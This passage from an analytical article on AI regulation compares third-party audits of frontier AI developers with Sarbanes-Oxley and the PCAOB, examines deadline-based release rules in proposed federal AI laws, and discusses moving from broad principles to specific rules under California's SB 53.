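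Those people come from a small group. One contributor to the Carnegie report now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. Ball, who advised on the report and proposed private governance in 2025, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 report that introduced "trust but verify". By November 2026 he was commenting on California's new recommendations as an executive at Anthropic. Such moves spread knowledge, but officials may have to judge their former colleagues or future employers.

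Governments could avoid some of these problems by examining developers directly. Fatima Faisal Khan makes this case in a June 2026 review for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan points out that governments usually rely on private assessors when officials have too much work, as with the many cloud services that American agencies use. That reason is weak here because there are only roughly five frontier developers. A government team might be faster to set up and easier to keep independent, though Khan accepts that a mixed system could make sense if the number of assessments grew. Private verifiers do have an advantage in hiring because they can pay more than most governments.

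### How Sarbanes-Oxley reformed companies and their auditors together

The United States faced a similar problem after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Both companies had outside auditors, and the accounting profession largely policed itself. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed how companies controlled their finances and who supervised the auditors.

The act required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts. Managers had to assess the internal controls behind those accounts, and at larger companies an outside auditor had to examine them too. The act made independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, and it barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited.

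The same law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Audit firms must register with the board before auditing public companies. It sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and can fine or ban them. Fees from companies pay most of its costs, and the SEC oversees it. The board was operating by the spring of 2003, while large companies did not need full audits of their controls until late 2004. Congress ordered both reforms at once, but the board had more than a year to prepare before the hardest audits began.

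The White House Accord adopts the part of this design that applies to companies but has no equivalent of the oversight board. No public body registers the auditors or inspects their files, and a developer that wants an easy audit can look for an auditor willing to provide one. A law could give these duties to a public body without replacing the Accord's other arrangements.

Sarbanes-Oxley had advantages that an AI law would lack. The SEC had existed since 1934, the country had thousands of trained auditors, and accountants broadly agreed on what accurate accounts looked like. But good controls did not make companies' business decisions safe. Lehman Brothers had certified accounts and an outside auditor when it collapsed in 2008. An AI audit that looked only at procedures could have the same weakness.

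### What happens when the government misses its deadline?

Khan reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which would let a developer release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline. The fewer models the testers could handle, the more this would weaken the testing requirement.

Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the government has enough staff to finish 12 evaluations on time. The other eight models, or 40 per cent, can go on sale without a finished evaluation. If R is the number of models submitted and C is the number the government can evaluate, then whenever R is larger than C:

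share released without a finished evaluation = 1 − C/R

If developers doubled their releases and the government hired nobody, the share would rise to 70 per cent. Even an agency with enough staff for the whole year could fall behind if several companies submitted models in the same month.

Beier and MacCarthy propose a different version, in which every frontier model would need a government licence based on an independent audit, but the audit would be "deemed approved after a set time". They compare this to American merger review, in which companies notify the government and then wait. But merger officials can lengthen the wait by demanding more information, and they can ask a court to block the deal. An AI law that copied only the deadline would lack these powers, which are much of what makes merger review effective.

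Khan suggests giving the testers a limited extension instead of letting the model go on sale automatically. This would be a reasonable compromise if delays were occasional, but it would only postpone the problem if the agency was permanently short of staff.

The stricter option keeps a product off the market until officials approve it, as American law has done with new medicines since 1962. Slow reviews then hurt companies, so they have a reason to want a better-funded regulator. In 1992 drug companies accepted a law that charged them fees so that the Food and Drug Administration could hire more reviewers and meet target dates. Under OpenAI's rule, by contrast, a developer would gain time whenever Congress underfunded the testers.

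Target dates can still distort decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before the agency's deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although agency officials disputed the data. Reviewers under pressure may approve a product they would otherwise have examined for longer. An AI agency would need enough staff to handle busy months as well as average ones.

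Khan also thinks OpenAI's plan could end state duties before the federal system is ready. Congress can override state laws with a single vote, but researchers may need years to develop the tests and train the assessors. For example, there is still no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. Congress could prevent a gap by keeping each state duty in force until someone other than the developers decides that a working federal duty is in place.

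Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a competing one that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This would give the testers' findings much more force, but mistaken tests would also do more harm, so the agency would need good methods before using this power.

### From broad principles to specific rules

California's law requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk but doesn't specify which tests to run. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that AI regulation should begin in roughly this way. A principle might require a developer to keep its models secure, while a rule might specify a particular test and the score a model must reach. Rules are easier to enforce and more predictable for companies, but they can become outdated or encourage box-ticking. Principles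 adapt better when nobody yet knows the best way to make a system safe.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build regulatory capacity. As officials learn which practices work, they can turn more principles into rules. The recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are still poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. It would be weaker if researchers already agreed on a reliable test.

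This path needs skilled officials early, because a principle is harder to enforce than a rule. Almost anybody can check whether a company reported an incident within 48 hours, but it takes an expert to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. SB 53 followed the first recommendation and did much less about the other two. As a result, the officials who mainly enforce its broad duties can penalise a missing document more easily than a poor one.

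Writing the rules can also take a long time. In 2022, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but Khan found that officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. AI regulators may have to use temporary definitions and revise them after each surprise, as California is now trying to do.

Experience can lead regulators to simplify rules too. In 2007, after companies complained about the cost, the board that oversees American auditors replaced its first standard for examining companies' internal controls with a shorter, more flexible one. The board could do this without a new act of Congress, whereas California's Department of Technology would have to ask the legislature before changing which developers SB 53 covers.
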